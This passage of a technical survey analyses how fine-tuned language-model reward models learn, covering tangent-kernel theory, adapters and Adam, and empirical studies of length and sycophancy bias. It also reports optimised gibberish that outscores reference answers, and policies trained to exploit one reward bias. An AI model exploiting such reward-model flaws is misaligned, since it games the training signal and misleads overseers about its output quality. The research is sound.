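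All the accuracy comparisons above used test examples from the same source as the training examples, so they would not show whether a kernel had adapted to a shortcut feature.

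## How fine-tuned language models depart from the assumptions

The linear theory assumes small random weights, linear layers, gradient descent with tiny steps and, for its cleanest results, whitened data. A reward model built from a language model violates all these assumptions. It starts from large pretrained weights and a new head. Developers usually train it with Adam for a single epoch, sometimes using small adapters while the original weights stay frozen. Some differences weaken the predicted effects, while others change only their timing or direction. Calculations without a cited source are short derivations, not published findings.

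### How a new reward head affects the layers below it

The score is w · h, where h is the final hidden state and w is the head. Its tangent kernel has two parts:

K(x, x′) = h · h′ + wᵀ J J′ᵀ w

J holds the derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the language model's weights. The first part comes from training the head and the second from training everything below it. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) uses the same split for a two-layer linear network.

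If developers start the head at zero, the second part of the kernel is initially zero and no gradient reaches the language model. The first step of gradient descent changes only the head, which moves in the direction of the average difference between paired pretrained hidden states. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an average difference of length 1, the head has length 0.005 after that step. The second part of the kernel is then 0.000025 times as large as with a head of length 1 in the same direction. A very small random head has a similar effect. Early training therefore amounts to fitting a linear head on fixed features, and the layers below start to change noticeably only once the head has grown.

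Adam removes most of this delay because it scales up small gradients. A zero head then blocks the lower layers only for the first step. Under the usual settings, the second step moves a typical weight in those layers by about 0.74 times the learning rate, however small the gradient is, as long as it is well above the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.

A large random head causes a different problem. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Kumar and colleagues on why fine-tuning good features under a random head can lower accuracy on data unlike the training data. A linear layer W below the head w shows how this can happen. Each update to W is a multiple of w gᵀ, where g is a weighted sum of training inputs. The features of a new input x change in proportion to g · x, so inputs unlike the training data keep their old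 features while the head changes for every input. Kumar and colleagues' remedy was to train the head alone first, then all the weights.

### Pretrained weights instead of small random ones

The conservation law of the linear theory holds for any initial weights, so it can show how much a pretrained layer will change. Take a two-layer linear network whose head starts at zero and whose first layer starts by multiplying every input direction by m. The law keeps WWᵀ − wwᵀ equal to m²I throughout training. If v is the weight vector that the whole network applies to the input and v̂ is its direction, the kernel of the hidden layer is

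m² x · x′ + |w|² (v̂ · x)(v̂ · x′), with |w|² (m² + |w|²) = |v|²

Training adds a spike along v̂ and leaves the pretrained similarities in place. The table shows the result once |v| has reached 1.

| Initial scale m | Squared length of the head | Strength of the spike relative to the original kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

With small initial weights, the spike is much larger than everything else, as in the rank-one theory. At m = 3, nearly all of the learning happens in the head, and the hidden layer hardly changes. The hidden layers of a reward model whose pretrained features are already large should therefore concentrate much less on the score's direction than the theory predicts. A probe for another property of the response would then need about as many labels as it did before reward training.

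Pretraining can also affect which function the network learns. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own weights and never mixes with the others. The training regime changes the final predictor in these networks, unlike in the fully connected linear networks discussed so far. Rich training favours functions that use few features, while lazy training spreads the weight over many.

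Anguita and colleagues prove that when several functions fit the fine-tuning data, the network learns the one with the smallest total penalty. The penalty on each feature depends on how strongly pretraining used it and on γ, the size at which developers re-initialise the head. Suppose pretraining started from an overall weight scale of 0.001, split equally between the layers, and gave one feature a coefficient of 1 and another a coefficient of 0. With γ = 0, the penalty for giving the unused feature a coefficient of 1 in fine-tuning is about 13 times the penalty for giving the used feature the same coefficient. The ratio is 1.9 for γ = 1 and 1.01 for γ = 10. (These figures use 2γ² where the paper prints γ², because solving the training equations gives an extra factor of 2.) A large new head therefore nearly removes the preference for pretrained features, and training becomes lazy. A small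 head preserves the preference, but they also prove that no choice of initial weights gives both the strongest possible reuse of pretrained features and the strongest preference for few features.

They tested these ideas on an 18-layer residual network, which they pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while starting with larger weights throughout the network reduced it. A smaller head helped when the number of fine-tuning examples was intermediate. Developers who build a reward model from an existing language model can no longer change the weights its pretraining started from, but they can choose the size of the head.

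Whether a shortcut persists may thus depend on the base model as well as the preference data. If pretraining left a strong feature for response length and only a weak one for factual accuracy, fine-tuning would more easily come to rely on length wherever either feature could explain the comparisons. Two base models fine-tuned on the same pairs could then give length different weights.

### Why width alone does not decide the regime

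Proofs of lazy training usually require very wide layers. Zhao describes their common structure, in which one assumes the kernel is stable, deduces that the weights move little, and then uses this small movement and the width to justify the assumption. The last step works only if the weights and the learning rate scale with the width in a particular way.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) contrasts NTK scaling with mean-field scaling and its generalisation, μP. NTK scaling multiplies each layer's weights by 1/√n for width n, and the change in each individual weight during training shrinks to zero as n grows. Under mean-field scaling and μP, the network continues to learn features.

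In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, NTK scaling divides the sum of the neurons' outputs by √n. If every weight moves by about 1/√n, each neuron changes the output by about 1/n, and all n together change it by about 1. The output can therefore fit the data while each neuron barely changes. Mean-field scaling instead divides the sum by n and multiplies the learning rate by n. Each weight then moves by about 1, so the features change substantially, while the output still changes by about 1.

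In deeper networks, the contrast is harder to see from the weights. The next table gives the orders of magnitude, ignoring constant factors, for a hidden layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the width of LLaMA-3-8B.

| Quantity | NTK scaling | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one weight at the start | 1/√n = 0.016 | 1/√n = 0.016 |
| Change in one weight | 1/n^1.5 = 0.000004 | 1/n = 0.00024 |
| Relative change in the whole matrix | 1/n = 0.02% | 1/√n = 1.6% |
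| Relative change in the activations | 1/√n = 1.6% | about 1 |

In μP, the weight changes align with the activations, so the effects of thousands of tiny changes add up, whereas those of the random initial weights mostly cancel. A layer can therefore learn new features while its weight matrix changes by only a percent or two. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) proves that in a solvable model, the kernel either stays constant as the dimension grows or changes by order one while the loss falls, depending on the model's scaling exponents.

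Work on preference learning sometimes assumes the lazy limit. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which presents a method for choosing which comparisons to collect, relies on a constant kernel. It cites a proof of kernel constancy for wide transformers, but leaves extending its own result to transformers for future work. The cited proof also depends on the scaling, so it does not show that a transformer fine-tuned in the usual way has a constant kernel.

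*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that the kernel of a wide pretrained transformer stays almost constant during fine-tuning, even with a new random head. In the paper's setting, however, pretraining is also lazy. The weights end pretraining within about 1/√n of their random initial values, so the pretrained kernel nearly equals the random network's kernel. The theory therefore leaves out the learned features that make a pretrained language model a good starting point for a reward model.

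### How far fine-tuning moves the kernel

Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, took the most direct measurements on a large language model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and found an average relative change below 1.1% in every group of weights. By the rough figures in the table, this is much closer to μP than to NTK scaling, so it is weak evidence of lazy training. Kowsher and Chen call weight drift only indirect evidence, because small weight changes could still rotate the kernel.

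They therefore also compared kernels before and after fine-tuning, using inner products of hidden states at a single token position. The cosine similarity between the two kernels was between 0.95 and 0.99 on BoolQ, with a median of 0.98. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was between 0.92 and 0.97, and nearly all the change came in the first of four epochs. In these runs, only the last 100 token positions passed gradients back to the weights. The hidden-state kernel is the first part of a reward model's tangent kernel, so these figures omit the part from the layers below the head.

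A kernel can keep a similarity of 0.98 to the original and still gain a lot of information about the labels. Kowsher and Chen measured the kernels' effective rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, and found values between 1.5 and 5.2 across three language models, so a few directions dominate. Suppose a kernel on 500 examples has one eigenvalue of 1, for a component shared by all the inputs, and 499 eigenvalues of 0.001, which gives an effective rank of 1.5. If training adds a spike of size 0.2 along balanced ±1 labels, the similarity to the original kernel is still 0.98. But with the shared component removed, as it would be in pair differences, training raises the alignment A from 0.04 to 0.99. Whether anything like this happened in LLaMA-3-8B is unknown, because the comparison did not involve labels.

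A second 2026 study, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues), compared predictions instead of kernels. It fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using Adam with weight decay and small adapters. It measured how far the fine-tuned model's outputs ended up from those of a linearised model, which keeps the pretrained tangent kernel throughout, and varied the strength of a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights. The table gives some of the results on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with sentiment labels.

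| Penalty | CoLA, distance from linearised model | CoLA, accuracy | SST-2, distance from linearised model | SST-2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.59% | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.57% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 80.15% | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.67% | 2.79 | 91.6% |

The strongest penalty kept the model closest to linear behaviour but lowered accuracy. Without a penalty, which is how most developers train, the gap from linear behaviour was larger on both tasks. On SST-2, though, a weaker penalty gave an even larger gap than no penalty, so the relation isn't as simple as the theory behind the penalty suggests. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues show that a penalty can make fine-tuning roughly linear, not that ordinary fine-tuning already is. They also point out that an earlier study by Malladi and colleagues found kernel behaviour, though not in every case, when a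 prompt turned the task into ordinary word prediction. A reward model replaces word prediction with a new scalar head, so that finding may not carry over.

*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) suggests an intermediate possibility. Zhou, Yang and colleagues trained standard convolutional networks from scratch on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their main example, the tangent kernel changed quickly for about 2,000 steps, then kept changing within a narrow region, which they call the cone effect. To test whether the later changes mattered, they froze the kernel at different times and continued with linearised training up to step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they froze the kernel, including after step 2,000. They also report a counterexample in which the kernel kept changing and no clear second phase appeared.

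Fine-tuning might resemble the second phase, since pretraining has already made the largest changes. The LLaMA measurements don't show whether the kernel has stopped changing or is still moving inside a cone, because Kowsher and Chen compared each epoch's kernel only with the pretrained one. Two kernels that each have a similarity of 0.94 to the pretrained kernel could have a similarity as low as 0.77 to each other.

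The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kowsher and Chen looked at the overall shape of hidden-state similarities, which a few dominant directions determine. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used a much smaller model and looked at its outputs, where small changes in many weights can add up. Zhou and colleagues studied networks without any pretraining. All the results are consistent with a kernel that keeps most of its pretrained shape during fine-tuning but changes enough to affect predictions.

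Some theories of language-model fine-tuning rule out kernel alignment by assumption. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which is about the alignment of a model's behaviour, assumes that the relative sizes of the kernel's entries stay roughly the same. It cites supporting evidence from short runs of full supervised fine-tuning on base models. If the assumption held exactly in a reward model, A could not change, because A does not depend on the kernel's overall size.

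Flexible behaviour is not evidence that a model's kernel has changed either. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) trained a fixed-kernel method to predict a linear function's output for a new input, given several examples of the function. In one experiment, the training data came from only 16 functions. With enough data, the method learned to infer functions it had never seen, but adding even more data from the same 16 functions made it worse at this. So a reward model could apply different standards to essays and sums, depending on the prompt, even if its kernel did not change in training. The experiment does not address how lazy fine-tuning is, and Turnbull and Simon note that feature learning can make such inference more efficient.

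### Anisotropic hidden states

Kowsher and Chen found low effective ranks, which show that pretrained hidden states are far from whitened. Tangent kernels are anisotropic too. Sun and Raskutti computed the tangent kernel of the language model GPT-Neo-1.3B on 100 examples from each of six tasks. The k-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to k raised to a power between −1.02 and −1.24. At those rates, the largest eigenvalue is about 110 to 300 times the hundredth.

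Under gradient descent with a fixed kernel and squared loss, fitting the hundredth direction would then take about 110 to 300 times as long as fitting the first, so a reward model trained for one epoch may learn only the leading directions. Silent alignment is unlikely to be complete on such anisotropic data. Training may stop before the kernel's spike has turned from Σβ to β, which would leave the excess weight on length described earlier.

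The eigenvalues alone are a poor predictor of accuracy, since they do not depend on the labels. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained adapters in different layers on IMDb film reviews. Accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%, even though the ratio of the kernel's largest to smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both, ranged from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which weight matrices had adapters. They found a closer relation between eigenvalues and accuracy when they compared different tasks using the same layers.

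The kernel's alignment with the labels also depends on which token's hidden state is used. Kowsher and Chen found that in LLaMA-3-8B before fine-tuning, the 64 leading directions of the hidden-state kernel explained almost none of the variation in a task's labels at the first token position but about 60% at the 45th. Hidden states at later positions can draw on more of the text. A reward model computes its score from the last token's hidden state, so its kernel may be partly aligned with the preference labels before training begins, and A would then increase less during training.

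These measurements all used single texts, but the Σ that matters for a reward model describes differences between the hidden states of two responses to the same prompt. All responses to a prompt may share the dominant directions, which would then cancel in the difference. Pair differences could therefore be more or less anisotropic than the hidden states.

### Attention and normalisation

An attention layer lets each token gather information from earlier ones. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the value and output matrices determine what information passes through. Within one attention head, no nonlinearity separates the value and output matrices, so the conservation law still holds between them under gradient descent with tiny steps, even though the whole network is nonlinear. But the law leads to rank-one layers only when the initial weights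 are small, and fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which aren't small.

In Kowsher and Chen's fine-tuning runs, the value and output matrices changed most, by 0.9% to 1.1%, and the query and key matrices least, by 0.2% to 0.5%. Fine-tuning mainly changed what information attention passed on, rather than which tokens that information came from. If the attention weights were fixed, each attention layer would be linear in its value vectors, so the linear theory may describe this part of a transformer better than the rest.

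Attention also lets the model use information from the prompt when it processes the response's tokens. Their features can therefore interact, and the prompt's influence need not cancel when the model compares two responses. This makes the linear theory's prediction that hidden layers lose prompt information one of the least likely to hold.

Most language models also normalise the final hidden state, which fixes its length apart from a learned factor for each coordinate. The gap between two scores then can't exceed 2|w||h|, where w is the head's weight vector and h is the normalised hidden state, so the model can widen the gap only by rotating the hidden states or increasing |w|. Increasing |w| also increases the gradients in the layers below, so late training may change the features more than early training did. That would break the second condition of the silent alignment theorem, which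 requires the kernel to stop changing shape early and then only grow.

### Adam, large steps and a single epoch

The conservation law holds for gradient descent but not for Adam. In the network f(x) = awx, which has one weight per layer, if both weights are positive and Adam increases each by η at every step, it conserves their difference rather than the difference of their squares. The weights take about 1/η steps to reach 1 whether they start at 0.01 or 0.0001. Adam therefore largely removes the long delay between alignment and fitting that occurs under gradient descent.

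Adam does not necessarily prevent concentration. In a linear network, the gradient for each layer is an outer product p bᵀ. Adam's first step roughly keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, which gives another rank-one matrix, sign(p) sign(b)ᵀ. The update therefore points along sign(b) instead of b. If the entries of b are Gaussian, the cosine between these directions is about 0.80. To test the predicted order of learning in a real reward model, researchers would need to compare early changes in scores with both Adam's actual updates and the average difference between preferred and rejected features.

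Short runs with small steps can keep the weights close to their initial values even if the network would learn new features in a longer run. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 800 steps, Adam can move a weight by at most about 0.008. If the updates change direction randomly from step to step, the typical movement is about 0.0003, or 1.8% of a weight of size 0.016. A drift of 1% may therefore reflect the short run and small steps more than the network. But training for only one epoch does not guarantee a stable kernel. In Kowsher and Chen's longest run, nearly all the measured change happened in the first epoch.

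Large learning rates can increase alignment. In full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel often rises until the learning rate is almost too large for stable training, then oscillates around that level, which researchers call the edge of stability. Jiang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images to roughly the same loss, and larger learning rates gave higher final values of A. Most of the increase came while the largest eigenvalue was falling. In one convolutional network, A rose by 0.10 over three steps in which the eigenvalue fell, and by only 0.016 over the next 27 steps.

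They explain this with a two-layer linear network whose layers have already become rank one. Once it fits the data, its kernel is

c² XᵀX + yyᵀ/c²

where c is the length of the output weights. If XᵀX has a very large eigenvalue, shrinking c lowers the largest eigenvalue of the kernel and strengthens the spike along y. Halving c makes the spike 16 times as strong relative to the rest. Very small steps would not trigger this process, so the original theory may underestimate alignment in networks trained with large ones. The benefit for generalisation seems small. In one comparison, raising the learning rate from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the test loss from 1.211 to 1.199 after the same amount of effective training. All of these experiments used the squared loss and gradient descent, with or without random batches, so they do not show whether Adam and the Bradley–Terry loss have the same effect.

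### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable product BA of two thin matrices. (Here A is a matrix, not the alignment measure.) The rank r, often 8 or 16, is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A usually starts random and B starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged at first. Only B changes in the first step, because A gets no gradient while B is zero. The same happens to the layer below a reward head that starts at zero.

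At the start of fine-tuning, the adapter's kernel replaces the inner product b · b′ of two inputs to the layer with (Ab) · (Ab′). A random A preserves inner products on average, with an error that depends on the rank r. For two orthogonal inputs of length 1, the error is typically about 0.35 when r = 8. Averaging over 64 adapted matrices with independent random A's reduces it to about 0.04. LoRA's initial kernel can therefore be close to that of full fine-tuning, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues' proof of a bound on the difference.

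LoRA's low rank would not prevent the concentration that the linear theory predicts, because a single score direction requires only a rank-one change. LoRA also does not guarantee lazy training, since Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured departures from linear behaviour in models with rank-8 adapters. However, developers can still recover the original features by removing the adapters before they fit a head for a second criterion.

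### No measurement against preference labels

No published study appears to have measured how closely the tangent kernel of a transformer reward model aligns with preference labels. In the closest experiment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-small, a small pretrained language model, on 1,024 IMDb reviews labelled +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The kernel's alignment with the labels rose during training, and rose further with larger learning rates. Kernel alignment can therefore happen in a pretrained transformer. But each label described a single text, the loss was the squared error, and the model was far smaller than a typical reward model.

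*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) distinguishes the question of whether a kernel has left the lazy regime from the question of what it has learned about the task. Kowsher and Chen's comparison of kernels before and after fine-tuning is evidence about the first question, and the BERT-small experiment is evidence about the second. Neither establishes what a kernel learns from preference data, where it could align with what people value, with a shortcut feature, or with both.

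Researchers could answer this question by computing the pair kernel on a few thousand comparisons before and after reward training, then doing the same for a model trained on randomly flipped preferences. They would need to report the two parts of the kernel separately. If the head starts at zero, the initial kernel contains only the hidden-state part, and the part from the layers below appears as the head grows. That could raise or lower A even if the language model's own features stayed the same.

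## What studies of trained reward models show

The linear theory makes predictions about concentration, the order of learning, the persistence of shortcuts, accuracy on pairs from the same source, and transfer. The studies below had other aims, and none measured a tangent kernel on preference data. Their results still rule out some versions of the theory and show how much of the behaviour could arise without kernel alignment.

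### Transfer with frozen features

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained linear heads on the frozen hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested every head on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a strong reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
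|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The margin is the size of the learned score gaps. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter at test time. For a linear head, take any direction v in feature space and compute

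(average of (v · z)² over training pairs) / (variance of v · h among test responses to the same prompt)

where z is the pair difference and h is the hidden state. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all directions. If training responses hardly differ in some direction but test responses differ a lot, connectivity is low, because the training data say little about the weight in that direction. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the learned score gaps that grows as connectivity falls. A pair keeps its correct order if this error is smaller than the true gap, so both quantities matter.

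Neither margin nor connectivity alone ranks the four datasets correctly by accuracy. HH-RLHF gives larger margins than SHP but lower accuracy, and SHP has the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy. Because there are only four datasets, which also differ in labelling rules and topics, the table is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it. In synthetic experiments where they varied the sampling of responses directly, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

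The hidden states stayed fixed here, so their kernel couldn't align during training. Accuracy still varied by 8 percentage points depending on the source of the training data. Coverage alone, without feature learning, could therefore explain part of the losses that Le and colleagues measured between datasets.

In a linear model, coverage and learning speed depend on the same eigenvalues. A direction with a small eigenvalue of Σ is hard to estimate and slow to fit, so a model that has learned little about it may have had too few informative pairs or too few training steps. The theory predicts transfer from the product of two datasets' average preferred-minus-rejected differences. Unlike connectivity, this product depends on the labels. Nobody has reported the product for these datasets, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction.

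### Whether other information survives

If training made the hidden layers exactly rank one, a probe on the last layer could recover nothing about a response except its score.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on the last-token hidden states of open reward models. They compared the results with those for language models from the same families. One sentence of the paper describes these baselines as trained on preferences, but their names are those of the original language models. The harmlessness probe was 80.4% accurate on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 90.9% and 86.5% accurate on two reward models built from LLaMA 3.1. The helpfulness probe was 66.3% accurate on the language model, and 71.1% and 69.8% accurate on the two reward models.

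Some of the probes probably learned only to give every response the same label, so a low score may not mean that a reward model lost information. RM-Gemma-2B reached only 54.5% on harmlessness, against 68.7% for the Gemma baseline. When the probe had to choose among three levels of harm instead of two, its accuracy was 45.5%. The two accuracies add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the probe called every response harmful in the first task and every response harmless in the second. UltraRM-13B also scored 54.5%, and five models tie at 90.9% on complexity.

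Each probe trained for one epoch with a learning rate of at most 0.00005, so it could fail to detect information that was present. RM-Gemma-2B's apparent loss is therefore weak evidence for concentration, and small gains on unbalanced properties such as complexity are equally weak evidence against it. The gains in harmlessness are more reliable, but they are also consistent with the theory if harmlessness affects the score.

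Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models of their own and used each to train a policy. For each property, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. The reward models were trained on different amounts of preference data, and more data may have improved both probe accuracy and win rate.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. For each of two trained reward models, they computed the difference between the last hidden states of the two responses in each pair, using a dataset of 550,000 comparisons, and found the directions in which these differences varied most. They then used each direction as a reward head. The table compares the head trained on the same comparisons with the best of the first 100 directions.

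| Test | Gemma-2B, trained head | Gemma-2B, best direction | Llama3-8B, trained head | Llama3-8B, best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 89.9% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 89.3% | 95.2% |

In a rank-one representation, every direction would rank pairs either as the trained head does or in reverse, so the best possible accuracy on humour with Gemma-2B would be 69.0%. Luo and colleagues picked the best direction using the test results, which inflates the figures, but not by enough to explain them. With about 80 pairs per attribute, the best of 100 random rankings, each usable in either direction, would typically reach only about 65%.

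The experimenters also chose weights for the 100 directions using only five labelled pairs per attribute. For Gemma-2B, this gave an average accuracy of 90.0% over five attributes, compared with 71.4% for the trained head. Random directions reached 77.1% or 84.8%, depending on the sampling method. Much of the information is therefore spread over many directions.

These results conflict with exact concentration but are compatible with the weaker form that the theory predicts for large pretrained weights, where training adds a spike along the score direction and leaves the other features in place. The performance of the first principal component is also consistent with this weaker form. This component is the direction of largest variance and is computed without preference labels, yet it ranks RewardBench pairs as well as the trained head does.

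Luo and colleagues' derivation of this match doesn't hold. It assumes that the pair differences average to zero, which removes the signal that drives the first step of training. It also requires a constant to be positive when it is actually −¼. With the correct sign, the only optimum of their penalised objective is a zero head. The match itself was still observed. Reward training may have produced it, or the language model's features may already have varied most along a direction that people prefer. Comparing the same directions before and after reward training would distinguish these explanations.

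### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much the prediction for a pair depends on having trained on that pair. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with adapters on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other five. The memorisation score is the average probability of the correct choice in the runs that trained on the pair minus the average in the runs that did not. A pair that averages 0.9 when included and 0.4 when held out scores 0.5.

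The first dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs with responses from 21 language models. The second, Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs with responses from a single model. Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by differences in 84 features, such as length, emotion and compliance with the request, and added the datasets' records about users and models. A small network predicted the memorisation scores from these descriptions with an R² of 0.39 on PRISM and 0.33 on Community Alignment.

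On held-out pairs, the reward models tended to favour the longer or more complex response. They needed little memorisation to fit pairs that followed this pattern, but often had to memorise pairs in which people had chosen the shorter response. They also favoured responses that did what the user asked, and memorised the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

The reward models also memorised accidents of data collection. In PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote each response was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models had apparently learned which language models' styles people usually liked, and memorised the exceptions. In Community Alignment, memorisation stood out among users with at most secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, and they didn't differ from other users in English proficiency or topics.

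A third pattern is harder to interpret. Pairs with a large difference in the users' ratings were memorised most, although these should be the easy ones. On PRISM, the training loss used the rating difference, which may have contributed. But the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not use it.

The kernel equation offers a natural explanation for the length results. Training on many pairs in which the longer response wins changes the score through a feature that new pairs share. Training on an exception can fit that pair through features specific to it, with little effect on other pairs. Any sufficiently flexible model could behave this way, whether its kernel is fixed or changes.

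Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs to make memorisation visible. Between the first and third epochs, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. This fits the earlier result that fitting every noisy label harms ranking. The held-out pairs came from new users in the same datasets, so the study shows that the models fall back on length for unseen pairs, but it didn't test them on data from a different source. The study is also correlational, and each held-out estimate rests on only five runs. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern.

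### Length and style on controlled pairs

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, varies style while holding the answer fixed. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In Easy pairs the correct response has the richer style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the incorrect response has the richer style.

In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a standard reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset. The model was 87.6% accurate on Easy pairs, 70.6% on Normal pairs and 42.4% on Hard pairs. On Hard mathematics questions it chose the correct answer only 21.4% of the time. This fits the prediction that a shortcut raises accuracy where it correlates with quality and lowers accuracy where the correlation reverses.

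The imbalance in the training data is usually much milder. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the longer response won 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, while the trained reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. The linear theory can produce this amplification. In the quality-and-length example, the longer response wins 63% of pairs and quality has a correlation of 0.40 with length, but after one gradient step the score's correlation with length is 0.91. If the features reveal quality, the correlation falls to 0.40 with enough training. Weak quality features would also produce a strong correlation, but it would persist with more training. The published figures are consistent with either early stopping or weak features.

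Reward models can also be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with three answers: an incorrect one of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct one at about 477 words. An older model based on DeBERTa often preferred the wordy correct answer to the incorrect one, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was short. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses.

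This finding conflicts with any claim that reward models simply learn to reward length. It fits the linear theory, in which the sign of the length weight follows the training comparisons, but also fits every other explanation based on the data equally well. The remaining length bias would count against the theory if it persisted despite clear quality features, balanced pairs and long training. It does not meet that condition, because nobody has shown that the curated data were balanced, and these models have difficulty recognising correct solutions.

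To remove length bias, Fein and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of concise answers from that of wordy ones, and deleted the resulting direction from the last hidden state. If p is the unit vector in this direction, the score changes from w · h to w · h − (w · p)(p · h). The same method greatly reduced biases for length, for answer position, and against expressions of uncertainty, without a significant loss on RewardBench 2. It worked poorly for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and for preferences between the styles of particular language models. This suggests that some shortcuts, but not all, act mostly through one direction of the final layer, as in a linear reward model.

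Separate shortcuts may also share features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which responses exploiting length and those exploiting sycophancy lay in nearly the same region of a reward model's representation. A detector trained on one kind also detected the other, and training a policy to exploit one also increased the other. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that some of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more information.

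### Text unlike any comparison

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used optimisation to find meaningless text that reward models score highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. In two versions of the experiment, the gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8, while GPT-5's reference answers averaged 17.5. It outscored the reference answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases.

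Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat the reference, so unfamiliar text doesn't usually score highly. But human comparisons almost never include gibberish, so training does little to constrain its scores. Some gibberish happens to score very high, and a strong enough search finds it. This is an extreme case of the value gap under optimisation, and it falls outside the single-index theory, which excluded inputs far from the data.

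A linear head on frozen features could fail in the same way, because training fixes its weights only in directions where the compared responses differ. The experiment therefore can't show whether kernel alignment contributed to the failure. It does show that accuracy on ordinary pairs, even the best on a benchmark, doesn't usefully limit the errors that optimisation can find.

### Reweighting the training pairs

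Interventions are better evidence about causes because experimenters change one part of training and observe the effect. The theory predicts that reliance on a shortcut should fall when developers reduce its correlation with the labels. They can do this without new data by giving less weight to pairs where the shortcut agrees with the label. In the earlier example, where the preferred response was longer in three of every four pairs, cutting the weight of the pairs with longer preferred responses to a third would make the average length difference zero.

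In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) identify preference pairs whose scores depend heavily on surface features during training. For each preferred response, they prepare edited versions with less formatting, repetition or confident wording but the same main content. If an edit changes the score gap a lot, or reverses which response scores higher, the pair gets less weight in that training step, down to a minimum of a tenth. They trained Qwen3 models with adapters for one epoch on HelpSteer3.

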